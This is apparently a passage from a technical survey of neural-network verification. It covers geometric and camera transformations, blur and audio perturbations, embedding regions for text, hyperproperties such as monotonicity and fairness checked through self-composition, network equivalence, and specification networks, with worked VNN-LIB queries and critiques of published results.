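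Loose bounds can also produce false counterexamples. Under shearing, which slants the image, VENUS reached a verdict on all 50 digits for the two-layer network. With single lines, it proved 20% and refuted 80%, and with double lines it proved 26% and refuted 74%. If both runs used the same digits, three images moved from "refuted" to "proved". A proof means that no sheared version of the image changes the label, so the three earlier counterexamples must have been images that the loose bounds included but shearing could not produce. The paper, however, describes its refuted cases as having valid counterexamples. A user can check a counterexample by applying the transformation with the reported parameter and running the network on the result.

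The alternative to better bounds is to split the range of angles and verify each piece separately. Batten and colleagues argue against relying on this because every piece needs its own bounds and its own call to the verifier. Cohen and colleagues made it cheap by replacing DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor evaluates for all pixels at once. Their results on 100 digits rotated by up to 30° in either direction favour splitting:

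| Method | Pieces | Images proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batten and colleagues | 10 | 91 | 28.3 s |
| Cohen and colleagues | 10 | 86 | 1.14 s |
| Cohen and colleagues | 60 | 98 | 0.40 s |

The network classifies 98 of the 100 digits correctly without rotation, so the last row is the best possible result. DeepG also proves 98 with 60 pieces, but takes 211 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. The times in the table also come from different machines.

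Splitting works well for one angle, but each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces. Cohen and colleagues needed 100 pieces for translation in two directions. At ten pieces per parameter, the six parameters of a camera's position and orientation would need a million pieces.

Splitting can't make up for bounds that are too crude. FGV, a faster tool, bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, which loses information. In a uniformly grey area, for example, shifting by t gives (1 − t)·0.5 + t·0.5, which is always 0.5, but separate intervals for the two terms give a range of 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10°, FGV's verification rate stopped at 23% even with a million pieces, while the method of Cohen and colleagues reached 65% with 20. FGV comes from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), which uses it to train networks that are easier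 to verify. On those networks, FGV matched the rates of Cohen and colleagues' newer method and was usually faster.

Larger images remain difficult to verify. On a TinyImageNet network from the 2024 competition, Cohen and colleagues verified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°. Randomized smoothing, which tests many noisy copies of an input, scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

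### When the camera moves

Rotating a flat picture is a poor model of a camera that turns or moves, because perspective changes too. Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extend the pixel bounds to this case. If the camera turns sideways by ψ, a pixel at horizontal position u comes from

> u₀ = x_c + f · (f·sin ψ + (u − x_c)·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − (u − x_c)·sin ψ)

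where f is the focal length and x_c is the centre of the image. The division adds a new task for the expert. Where the denominator reaches zero, the lookup position jumps to infinity and has no finite slope, so someone has to show that this never happens in the range of interest. In the experiments, it happened only between 72° and 90°.

The formula for a moving camera holds for flat objects, such as road signs and runways, when nothing blocks the view and the lens distortion is known. If the camera only turns in place, the object does not have to be flat. In both cases, the proof depends on what fills the parts of the new image that lay outside the original photograph. For CIFAR-10 images and a sideways turn of up to 2.5°, VENUS proved 34% of cases when those parts were filled with black and 42% when they were filled by repeating or mirroring the pixels at the border.

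For turns of up to 5°, the percentage of images proved was:

| Camera turn | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25 | 7 |

Roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture, and networks are often trained on rotated pictures. The networks for German traffic signs had no proved cases for any camera movement, although 178 checks timed out. Networks for the same signs had already failed nearly every norm-ball query in Afzal and colleagues' experiments. A runway classifier that was not trained for robustness passed for 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm and for 1% when the camera turned by up to 1°.

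Durand and colleagues report that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were less robust to pitch, yaw and two of the three directions of movement than to the norm balls in the 2021 competition. This comparison is weak because a 5° rotation doesn't correspond to any particular ε. The benchmark images also lack camera data, so the researchers had to choose a focal length.

Computing the set of inputs can take longer than verifying it. For CIFAR-10, computing the pixel bounds took 1,859 seconds on average and verification took 41. The figures for MNIST were 42 and 8 seconds. Verification took longer only for the traffic signs, at 5,324 seconds compared with 293 for the bounds.

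### Putting the transformation in front of the network

Another encoding expresses the transformation as extra layers placed before the network and makes the transformation's parameters the new inputs, so neither the verifier nor the query format has to change. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019).

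A brightness change needs one layer, which takes a single input s and adds it to every pixel of the seed. The layer's outputs form the diagonal that Albarghouthi's box only encloses. The writer can then replace each brightened value x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which keeps it in the valid range by turning anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the table of weights is called a kernel. For a fixed image, the fully blurred version is just another fixed image. Duong, Le and Nguyen, in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, therefore use one input z between 0 and 1 and a single linear layer:

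> perturbed image = seed + z · (blurred seed − seed)

The two-input network from earlier shows what this gains. At the seed (0.8, 0.3), class 1 leads class 2 by 0.1. Full blur makes both pixels 0.55, so the added layer computes x0 = 0.8 − 0.25z and x1 = 0.3 + 0.25z. Class 1's lead over class 2 becomes 0.1 + 0.5z and its lead over class 3 stays at 0.5, so no amount of blur changes the label. A norm ball that covers the same blur needs ε = 0.25 and contains the input (0.8, 0.05), where class 2 wins. The query for the extended network is short:

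```
; the strength of the blur, z
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0))
(assert (<= X_0 1))

; not Q: class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The query no longer contains the seed image, because its pixel values are now constants in the ONNX file. Each image therefore needs its own copy of the network, and a reviewer who reads only the query cannot tell which image or transformation it concerns.

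The same layer handles audio filters such as an echo, but time-warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others, needs additional operations. Each moment in the warped recording is a weighted average of moments in the original, with weights max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is the difference between two positions. Computing a weight for every pair of positions enlarged one speech network from 41,000 neurons to 48 million. Verifiers could solve none of the time-warping problems until the researchers replaced |k| with ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k) and merged neighbouring linear operations.

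With these changes, a verifier called NeuralSAT did better on filters than on time-warping. For two networks that recognize spoken commands, it proved 296 of 360 filter problems at full strength, refuted 45 and timed out on 19. For time-warping, it proved 281 of 360 problems at up to 10% strength but only 19 at up to 30%, and timed out on all the others. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 78% over 5,508 problems in speech, heart monitoring and images, counting counterexamples as successes. The paper's tables add up to proofs for 64%.

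### How much blur does one variable cover?

A single z covers every strength of one blur, but not every direction. In 2025, Brückner and Lomuscio published a version that can mix several kernels, but mixing a horizontal blur with a 45° blur smears the image in both directions at once, which is not the same as a blur at 30°. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues try to cover the angles in between by giving each weight in the kernel its own variable. For all angles from 0° to 45° in a 5 by 5 kernel, they mark the 11 positions that the blur line can pass through and let the weight at each one vary from 0 to 0.2.

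This set contains much more than blur. A real motion blur of this size has five weights of 0.2, which add up to 1 and preserve the image's brightness. If all 11 weights are 0, the image turns black, and if all are 0.2, it becomes 2.2 times as bright. Unlike its example, the paper's general definition also adds the original image to the result. Under that definition, the total weight ranges from 1 to 3.2, and the set does not include a full blur.

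The choice of set changes the results. For angles from 0° to 30°, αβ-CROWN proved 189 of 270 cases and refuted 48 when the set mixed blurs at fixed angles. With separate weights, it proved 98 and refuted 136. Duong and colleagues conclude that the fixed angles miss counterexamples at the angles in between. They may be right, but the set with separate weights is larger, which can only add counterexamples, and these figures do not show how many of the new ones are actual blurs at some angle.

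Duong and colleagues also combined blur with independent noise on each pixel, and compared this with the norm-ball baseline of noise alone. Noise alone gave counterexamples in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the network, and the combination gave them in 24% to 99%. They counted only counterexamples that a measure of visual similarity rated as close to the original, which should exclude the black images. The baseline may be weaker than it looks, though, because its rates on two of the networks match those reported elsewhere in the paper for noise of 0.01, while the main set-up uses 0.04.

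### Learning the set from data

Some transformations have a formula that a verifier cannot process, and others have no formula. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, encountered the first problem. The sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact blur function, but the function used operations that verifiers do not support. The researchers trained a small network to imitate the function, taking four parameters as input (two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target), and fed the network's output into the detector.

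The verifier then proves a property of the imitation. *veriFIRE* justifies this by arguing that the imitation's error is negligible next to the sensor's own noise. How small the error must be depends on the detector's margin. In the two-input example, class 1 leads by 0.1 at z = 0, so if the true second pixel were 0.06 darker than the imitation's, class 2 would win, but the proof would still hold for the imitation. One remedy is to let each pixel of the imitation's output vary by the largest possible error, using the same kind of noise layer that Duong and colleagues combine with blur. But this requires a limit on the error that holds for all parameter values, and testing a sample of them does not provide one.

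For changes such as weather or lighting, there may be no exact function to imitate. The expert can instead use a generative model, which is a network trained on real images to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image. The expert puts the generator before the classifier and bounds the latent vector, usually with a box. Someone has to train the generator, find a latent vector that reproduces the seed, and decide how large the box should be. The verifier also has to process all of the generator's layers, so its bounds are already loose when they reach the classifier.

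A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator produces from that box, not real snow scenes that it cannot produce. The proof may also fail because of an unrealistic image that the generator can produce. An engineer can compare the imitation of the wildfire sensor with the manufacturer's function, but can compare a generator trained on photographs only with more photographs. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) use latent spaces to verify complicated three-dimensional changes. Durand and colleagues call this approach very efficient, but object that it modifies the network and doesn't use exact formulas where they exist.

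### Changes of wording

An image can be rotated by half a degree, but replacing "film" with "movie" has no intermediate steps. If the permitted changes are a list of synonyms, the set of inputs is finite. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, versions. Running the network on all of them is slow but possible, and it proves the property without a verifier. A 20-word sentence with the same number of choices has about 95 trillion versions, which is too many to run.

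Verifiers therefore work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software produces from sentences. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings, so a region around one sentence's embedding can represent that sentence's paraphrases. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio and colleagues study the mismatch between such a region and the sentences it is supposed to represent, a problem they call the embedding gap.

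Experiments show that a small norm ball around a sentence's embedding contains few paraphrases that were not used to build it, while a larger ball contains more but is harder to verify. An alternative is to generate paraphrases of the sentence, embed them, and enclose the resulting points in a geometric shape.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" at (0.30, 0.50) and two paraphrases at (0.42, 0.52) and (0.34, 0.60). The smallest ball around the original that contains both paraphrases has ε = 0.12 and an area of 0.0576. The smallest box around the three points has an area of 0.012, about a fifth as much. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, which magnifies the difference. If a box is half as wide as the ball in each of 30 dimensions, its volume is about a billionth of the ball's.

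The tighter box can still be both too small and too large. A new paraphrase at (0.44, 0.55) falls outside it, so the proof doesn't cover that sentence. Most points inside the box match no sentence, so a counterexample at one of them gives the user no sentence to read or test. The box could also contain a sentence with a different meaning, for which the required label would be wrong.

*NLP Verification* points out that if regions built from paraphrases do better on both measures, the reason may be that they have a suitable volume rather than a better shape. A fair test would compare them with norm balls of the same volume. The choice of paraphrases also matters, because a box built from spelling mistakes covers different sentences from one built from synonyms. If the verifier receives only the classifier that follows the embedding step, the proof does not cover the software that maps a new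 sentence to a point in the embedding space.

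## How are properties that compare several runs or several networks encoded?

Every query so far has described a single run of the network, but some requirements relate two or more runs. For example, if a higher income must never lower a credit score, a score of 0.4 breaks the rule only if an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income scores higher. Such requirements are called hyperproperties, and their counterexamples are pairs or larger groups of inputs.

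Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty by the combinations of inputs it covers and the relation that must then hold between inputs and outputs. The relation has to mention the inputs because some properties compare the change in the output with the change in the input. The most common examples are:

| Property | Covers | Requires |
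|---|---|---|
| Global robustness of scores | x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ |
| Global robustness of classes | x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | same class for x and x′ |
| Monotonicity in feature i | x and x′ with x_i ≤ x′_i and all other features equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Lipschitz continuity | any x and x′ | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ |
| Dependency fairness | x and x′ that differ only in a sensitive attribute | same class for x and x′ |
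| ε-equivalence of f and g | any x | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε |
| Top-1 equivalence of f and g | any x | same class from f and g |

The last two compare two networks on one input, but the encoding is nearly the same.

### Copying the network

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query cannot refer to a second run (version 2.0 adds syntax for several networks), so the usual workaround is self-composition, a technique from program verification. The writer places two copies of the network side by side in one ONNX file, constrains the pair of inputs, and compares the two outputs. The verifier treats the result as a single network with twice as many inputs and outputs.

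Suppose a small network scores loan applicants from their income and debt, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

```
h1    = ReLU(income - debt)
h2    = ReLU(income - 0.5)
score = h1 - 0.5 * h2
```

To check that the score never falls as income rises, the writer needs four inputs and two outputs. Without the declarations and the bounds of 0 and 1 on each input, the query is:

```
; X_0, X_1: income and debt of applicant A
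; X_2, X_3: income and debt of applicant B
; Y_0, Y_1: scores of A and B

; P: B earns at least as much as A and has the same debt
(assert (>= X_2 X_0))
(assert (>= X_3 X_1))
(assert (<= X_3 X_1))

; not Q: B scores at least 0.001 less than A
(assert (>= Y_0 (+ Y_1 0.001)))
```

The margin of 0.001 is needed because the negation of "B scores at least as high as A" is a strict inequality. If the writer asserted only that Y_0 is at least Y_1, any applicant paired with an identical copy would count as a counterexample. With the margin, a proof rules out only drops of 0.001 or more.

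The verifier could return two applicants with a debt of 0.9 and incomes of 0.5 and 0.8. Neither earns more than they owe, so h1 is zero for both, and the scores are 0 and −0.15. Testing only applicants with more income than debt would miss this drop, because their scores always rise with income. The network is monotonic in income for applicants with a debt of at most 0.5, which is enough if the bank lends only to them.

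### Networks that generate the pairs

The query above relates inputs to one another, but some verifiers accept only a box of inputs. Boetius and Leue therefore build the relation into the network. Their construction needs a verifier that can check that a single output is never negative over a box of inputs.

They put an auxiliary network before the copies to generate the permitted pairs. For the credit example, it can take three numbers, a, b and the debt, each between 0 and 1. It gives applicant A the smaller of a and b, gives applicant B the larger, and gives both the same debt. Ordinary layers can do this exactly, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). A second auxiliary network after the copies computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the required relation holds, which here is B's score minus A's. For relations that combine several comparisons, it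 takes a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". The query shrinks to three pairs of bounds and one line:

```
; not Q: B's score minus A's score is at most -0.001
(assert (<= Y_0 -0.001))
```

Boetius and Leue's own formula for monotonicity orders the chosen feature across the two inputs but lets the other features differ, so it is much stronger than monotonicity. It would compare an applicant with an income of 0.4 and no debt, who scores 0.4, with one whose income and debt are both 0.5, who scores 0, and the network would fail even on the set where it is monotonic. Passing the same debt to both copies of the network, as above, corrects this.

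Other hyperproperties need different generators. For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a shift of at most ε per coordinate, and returns x and the shifted input, clipped to the valid range. For dependency fairness with a five-valued sensitive attribute, it takes one applicant and returns five versions, one for each value, so the verifier must process five copies of the network. Boetius and Leue consider this notion of fairness too simple because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, which does not ensure fairness in practice.

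They prove that the composed network satisfies the ordinary property exactly when the original network satisfies the hyperproperty. They did not verify any networks, but for future experiments they suggest αβ-CROWN, which already accepts networks with this kind of branching structure.

Sometimes one copy of the network is enough to check a narrower property. *veriFIRE* checks a wildfire detector with one query for each pair of background and target. A linear layer adds the target to the fixed background at an intensity s between 1 and a chosen maximum. But a constraint on a single run can compare the output only with a constant, such as the score at s = 1, so it can't rule out a score that rises and then partly falls back.

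### Why plain global robustness is the wrong property

No useful classifier satisfies global robustness of classes, which applies the local robustness condition to every input instead of one fixed seed. A continuous classifier that predicts more than one class on a connected set of inputs has a decision boundary, where the top scores tie. Inputs on opposite sides of this boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still get different labels. For example, the three-class network from earlier assigns (0.5, 0.26) to class 1 and (0.5, 0.24) to class 2.

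Reducing ε does not help. Any two inputs with different labels can be connected by a sequence of inputs, each less than ε from the next. The label must change between two consecutive inputs in the sequence, and that pair is a counterexample. The property therefore holds only for a network that gives every input the same label.

Limiting the change in scores instead of classes avoids the contradiction, and it suits a controller whose output is an acceleration. It doesn't suit a classifier, because a small change in scores can still change the label. Boetius and Leue encode another fix, which gives the classifier an extra class meaning "not robust here" and accepts any pair of inputs in which at least one receives that class.

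### Requiring agreement only where the network is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the original classes and exempt the inputs near the boundary. For a confidence threshold κ, they require:

> for all x and x′, if x and x′ are close and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

The network has to be confident on only one of the two inputs. The same formula expresses global fairness if "close" is redefined to mean that the two inputs differ in their sensitive attributes and are nearly equal in the others.

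Athavale and colleagues encode the property with two copies of the network in Marabou. Marabou has no operator for "not equal", so they run separate queries for each class. It also doesn't support softmax, so they calculate limits on the confidence from the winner's lead g over the runner-up. These are the same limits that Afzal and colleagues use, but written with the sigmoid function, sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For n classes, the lower limit is sig(g − ln(n − 1)). The published version has a plus sign in front of ln(n − 1), which would put the confidence of three tied classes at 67% or more when it is 33%. The paper's error analysis uses the correct sign. They replace the sigmoid curve with 35 straight segments, which they select with nested minimum and maximum operations because Marabou has no "if".

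The approximate confidence can be lower than the true value by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² for n classes, plus a small error from the segments. This bound is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To certify a three-class network at κ = 0.999, they therefore run the query at 0.828. For ten classes, they would have to run it below 0.5, where their soundness theorem no longer applies. They put the practical limit at two to five classes.

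Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with at most 50 neurons each, trained on data about credit risk, income, law students and criminal defendants. For the German Credit network, Marabou found counterexamples to robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. The researchers conclude that the network is robust at all input distances when its confidence is at least 0.75.

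That conclusion implies the proof is vacuous. If inputs at any distance count as close, a single applicant above the threshold would force all other applicants to have the same label. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels, so no applicant can exceed the threshold. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass this way, but they do not connect the problem to this result.

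The income and law-school networks passed at every threshold above 0.5, which is also less reassuring than it seems. With two classes, the predicted class's confidence exceeds 0.5 except in a tie, so a threshold just above 0.5 exempts almost nothing. The property is then close to the plain version, which only a constant classifier satisfies.

Marabou took about ten seconds to prove that the German Credit network treats gender fairly at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and about eleven to prove the same for age. For the network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, it found a counterexample involving ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99. The network's actual confidence on that counterexample was 0.969. Proving fairness at 0.999 took almost three hours. The network is therefore unfair below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the range between is undecided. The guarantee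 may cover very few defendants, because it applies only when the network is at least 99.9% confident.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoid softmax by measuring confidence as the lead itself. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest lead above which a given perturbation never changes the label, so the user doesn't have to supply a threshold. It does this by looking for the most confident input whose label the perturbation can change. If the search runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower bounds on this lead. The result is on the logit scale, so it is harder to compare across networks than a percentage.

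The search also covers every possible image, including noise, so the required lead may be higher than any realistic image would justify.

### What copying costs

Two copies of a network have twice as many ReLUs as one, so with N undecided ReLUs per copy, the number of combinations of states can grow from 2^N to 2^(2N). In the credit example, which has two ReLUs, it grows from 4 to 16. With 100 ReLUs, it grows by a factor of 2^100.

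Copying also makes the bounds less precise. Suppose the bank limits debt to 0.5, which makes the credit network monotonic. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, so both scores lie between −0.25 and 1. These bounds allow B to score as much as 1.25 less than A, because bounding the copies separately leaves out the fact that the two applicants have the same debt and that B earns more.

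A better method is to bound the difference between the copies at every layer. Let t be B's extra income. The input to each ReLU is higher by t in B's copy, and a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so h1 and h2 are each higher by an amount between 0 and t. B's score can then be at most 0.5t lower than A's, which reduces the bound on the drop from 1.25 to 0.5.

Splitting into cases closes the remaining gap. If both incomes are below 0.5, h2 is zero in both copies and the score cannot fall. If both are above 0.5, both ReLUs are active and the score rises by 0.5t. If the incomes lie on opposite sides of 0.5, one can compare each applicant with a third applicant who earns exactly 0.5.

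VHAGaR shares information between copies in a similar way. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4 by 4 image in which the perturbation blackens one corner pixel. Three of the four neurons in the first layer do not depend on that pixel, so their values and ReLU states must be the same in both copies. This leaves the solver three fewer states to decide. The fourth neuron has a positive weight on the pixel, so its value cannot be higher in the perturbed copy than in the original. The solver can pass this inequality on to the next layer.

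In experiments with a three-hour time limit, the gap between VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The shared information and a search for good starting counterexamples together made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster.

The most recent work on difference bounds still leaves most problems unsolved. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on RaVeN, a tool that tracks differences as in the credit example. When RaVeN's bounds are too loose, the paper's tool, SABRE, splits the problem into two cases according to which copy has the higher input to a neuron. Of 817 problems about global robustness of scores, RaVeN solved 115 and SABRE solved another 204, for a total of 39%. Splitting on differences usually worked better than the older approach of splitting on the state of each ReLU, but on CIFAR-10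 it solved 23 additional problems, while two versions of the older approach solved 28 and 31.

In the image experiments, the "global" properties covered only pairs of inputs within the same box around a seed image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. Only the experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance networks covered the full range of operating conditions, and there the two tools together solved 109 of 230 problems.

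### Comparing two networks

A developer who removes weights from a large network to make it faster may want proof that the smaller one behaves the same way. This property is one of the easier ones to specify, because the original network defines the correct answer. The composed file contains both networks and passes the same input to each.

The choice between the two kinds of equivalence still matters. Suppose the old network gives two classes scores of 0.51 and 0.50, and the new one gives them 0.50 and 0.51. The networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.01 but predict different classes.

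Separate bounds are especially loose here because the two networks have similar weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies a value between 0 and 5 by 1 in the old network and by 0.98 in the new one. Separate ranges of 0 to 5 and 0 to 4.9 allow a difference of 5, although the true difference is at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. VeryDiff, a tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), tracks this difference through both networks. Its median speedup over earlier ε-equivalence tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons.

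The method did not help with Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues explain that a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs is useful only if the old network's top class leads by more than those outputs can differ, and Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the lead is almost zero. On large sets of inputs, the property is usually false because removing weights changes some predictions.

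Teuber and colleagues use a remedy similar to that of Athavale and colleagues. The new network has to agree with the old one only where the old one's confidence is at least δ, where δ is 50% or more. They replace the 35 segments with the minimum lead that Afzal and colleagues use for relaxed robustness. They prove that this is always more precise than the segments, though it is still loose when there are many classes.

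VeryDiff certified 327% more queries of this kind than αβ-CROWN. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the median speedup was over 300-fold. These gains depend on the two networks having similar weights, so they may not carry over to a replacement trained from scratch.

### Fairness and monotonicity in theory and in training

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, which both compare runs, are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, the same complexity class as checking that an output stays within an interval. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved this for monotonicity. Wurm adds that the equivalence concerns only complexity, since the specifications differ and naturally need different software to produce the queries. Complexity classes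 also do not distinguish between 2^N and 2^(2N), a difference that matters a great deal in practice.

One unfair pair is enough to refute a fairness property, so a yes-or-no answer may not show how widespread the unfairness is. *FairQuant* (2024) therefore divides the whole input domain into parts and reports the percentage of inputs it can certify as fair and the percentage it can show to be unfair. These percentages apply to real applicants only if applicants are spread evenly over the domain.

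Verification also leaves an unfair network as unfair as before, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out in proposing to certify individual fairness through training instead.

For monotonicity, a developer can avoid the query. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses networks in which every weight is replaced with its absolute value. With an activation function such as ReLU, raising an input can then never lower the output. In the credit network, the weight of −0.5 on h2 would become 0.5, which removes the counterexample. But the weight of −1 on debt would become 1, so owing more would raise an applicant's score. The developer would have to input the negative of the debt, and would still need to decide for every feature whether the score should rise or fall with it.

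## What can be specified when no formula captures the concept?

A self-driving car should brake when a stop sign comes into view. The postcondition is easy to write because braking is one of the network's outputs. The precondition is that the image shows a stop sign, which no constraint on pixels defines. A formula would have to cover signs of every size, angle and colour, anywhere in the image.

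### Labelled examples as the specification

Instead of a formula, the writer usually takes a set of labelled photographs and requires the network to give the right answer everywhere in a small norm ball around each one. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call this "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. A specification for stop signs then covers, rather than every stop sign, only images that are almost identical, pixel by pixel, to one of the photographs.

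Hardly any new image meets that condition. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MNIST. For one handwritten 1, the closest of about 6,000 training images of the same digit is at a distance of 0.53, so at least one pixel differs by more than half the range from black to white. But an image that the network gets wrong is only 0.2 away, so no verifier, however fast, can prove robustness on a ball that reaches from one of these 1s to the other. Even if a verifier proved robustness at ε = 0.2 around all 60,000 training images, the proofs would cover none of the 10,000 test images.

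The writer would like to cover the data manifold, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as the inputs that the network will encounter in operation. It is usually a tiny part of the input space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static, and there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it. But specifying the manifold would mean defining which lists of numbers are possible photographs of a road, including roads and weather that nobody has photographed yet. That is at least as hard as defining a stop sign. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) describe representing such data soundly and completely as an unsolved problem. Small norm balls leave out real images, the full range of pixel values includes noise, and a generative model can do both.

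### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the missing formula with a second network, g, which someone trains only to recognize stop signs. They call it a specification network. Their language, NeSAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), lets a logical formula refer to the outputs of several networks. If f is the network that steers the car, the stop-sign rule is:

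> { x1 = x2 }  y1 ← f(x1) and y2 ← g(x2)  { if y2 = yes, then y1 = decelerate }

The first pair of braces holds the precondition, which is that both networks receive the same image. The middle part runs the networks, and the last pair of braces holds the postcondition.

Verification works as it does for comparing two networks. Xie and colleagues translate every neuron of f and g into a constraint, add the negated postcondition, and pass everything to a modified version of Marabou that they call NSV. (Cordeiro and colleagues list NeSAL as having no implementation, but the 2022 paper describes this one and links to its code.) For a verifier that reads VNN-LIB 1.0, the writer could put both networks in one ONNX file with a shared input. Apart from the declarations and the pixel bounds, the query would be:

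```
; Y_0 to Y_3: f's scores for left, right, accelerate, decelerate
; Y_4, Y_5:   g's scores for "stop sign" and "no stop sign"

; g reports a stop sign
(assert (>= Y_4 Y_5))

; not Q: some other command scores at least as high as decelerate
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_3) (>= Y_1 Y_3) (>= Y_2 Y_3)))
```

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on very small classifiers for MNIST digits and ten classes of German traffic signs, not on a driving network. The property closest to the stop-sign rule requires f to output class c whenever a detector for class c gives a positive result. NSV proved this property for all the traffic-sign networks (50 tasks). On MNIST, it found counterexamples in every task except one, which timed out. The other two properties, which concerned confidence on familiar images and the equivalence of two networks, failed in every task.

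The 50 proofs are surprisingly strong because they cover every possible image of 16 by 16 pixels, including noise, on which nobody trained f and g to agree. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution explains the result. Another possible explanation is that the detectors rarely output yes, since a detector that always outputs no makes the property true for any f. Each detector had three hidden layers of five neurons, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy. Running them on labelled test signs would show how often they output yes when they should.

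The same language offers a way to approximate the data manifold. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an input and then reconstruct it, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. The writer can therefore require a property P only where the reconstruction is close to the input:

> { true }  y1 ← f(x) and y2 ← g(x)  { if ‖x − y2‖ ≤ ε, then P(x, y1) }

Xie and colleagues show two counterexamples that resemble digits, but they could not find any without this condition. Such counterexamples are more useful for debugging, but they do not show that the condition admits most real digits. The autoencoder had one hidden layer of ten neurons and had to reproduce every pixel within a tolerance of 0.05 to 0.14. The paper does not report how many test images met the condition.

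The stop-sign rule can be proved even if g is sometimes wrong. If g misses a sign that is half covered by snow, the proof does not apply to that image, and the car may accelerate. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the proof guarantees that the car brakes for the balloon. If the proof fails, a person has to look at the counterexample to see which network made the mistake.

Xie and colleagues answer that the specification network should be trained on different data from f, and preferably have a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also propose public repositories of such networks, or reference networks from regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV. Separate training makes shared mistakes less likely, but both datasets could still lack snow-covered signs. The claim about real signs still depends on g's miss rate, which only testing can estimate.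 One could test f directly instead, but one body could test a reference network very thoroughly, and many manufacturers could then verify their own networks against it.

This works only if verifiers can handle both networks at once. Xie and colleagues explicitly do not address scalability. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods such as Marabou cannot handle high-dimensional inputs and large networks.

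Neider has since co-written a more cautious paper with Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They still include networks inside logical specifications as one useful mechanism, but warn that a mistake in converting an image into a predicate can invalidate all the reasoning that follows, even when the data has the right format. They want components that do this conversion to report "unknown" when their uncertainty is too high. The stop-sign rule could then require braking on "yes" or "unknown", which would cover the snowy sign if g reported "unknown" for it, but would also cause more unnecessary braking.

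### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues take the specification from the network under test instead of training another one. A neural activation pattern is a pair of lists, one of ReLU neurons that must be active and one of ReLU neurons that must be inactive. Neurons on neither list are free. To extract a pattern for the digit 1, the 2022 method takes three steps:

1. Run all training images labelled 1 through the network and record how often each neuron is active.
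2. Put a neuron on the active list if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and on the inactive list if it is active for at most 1 − δ.
3. Leave all other neurons free.

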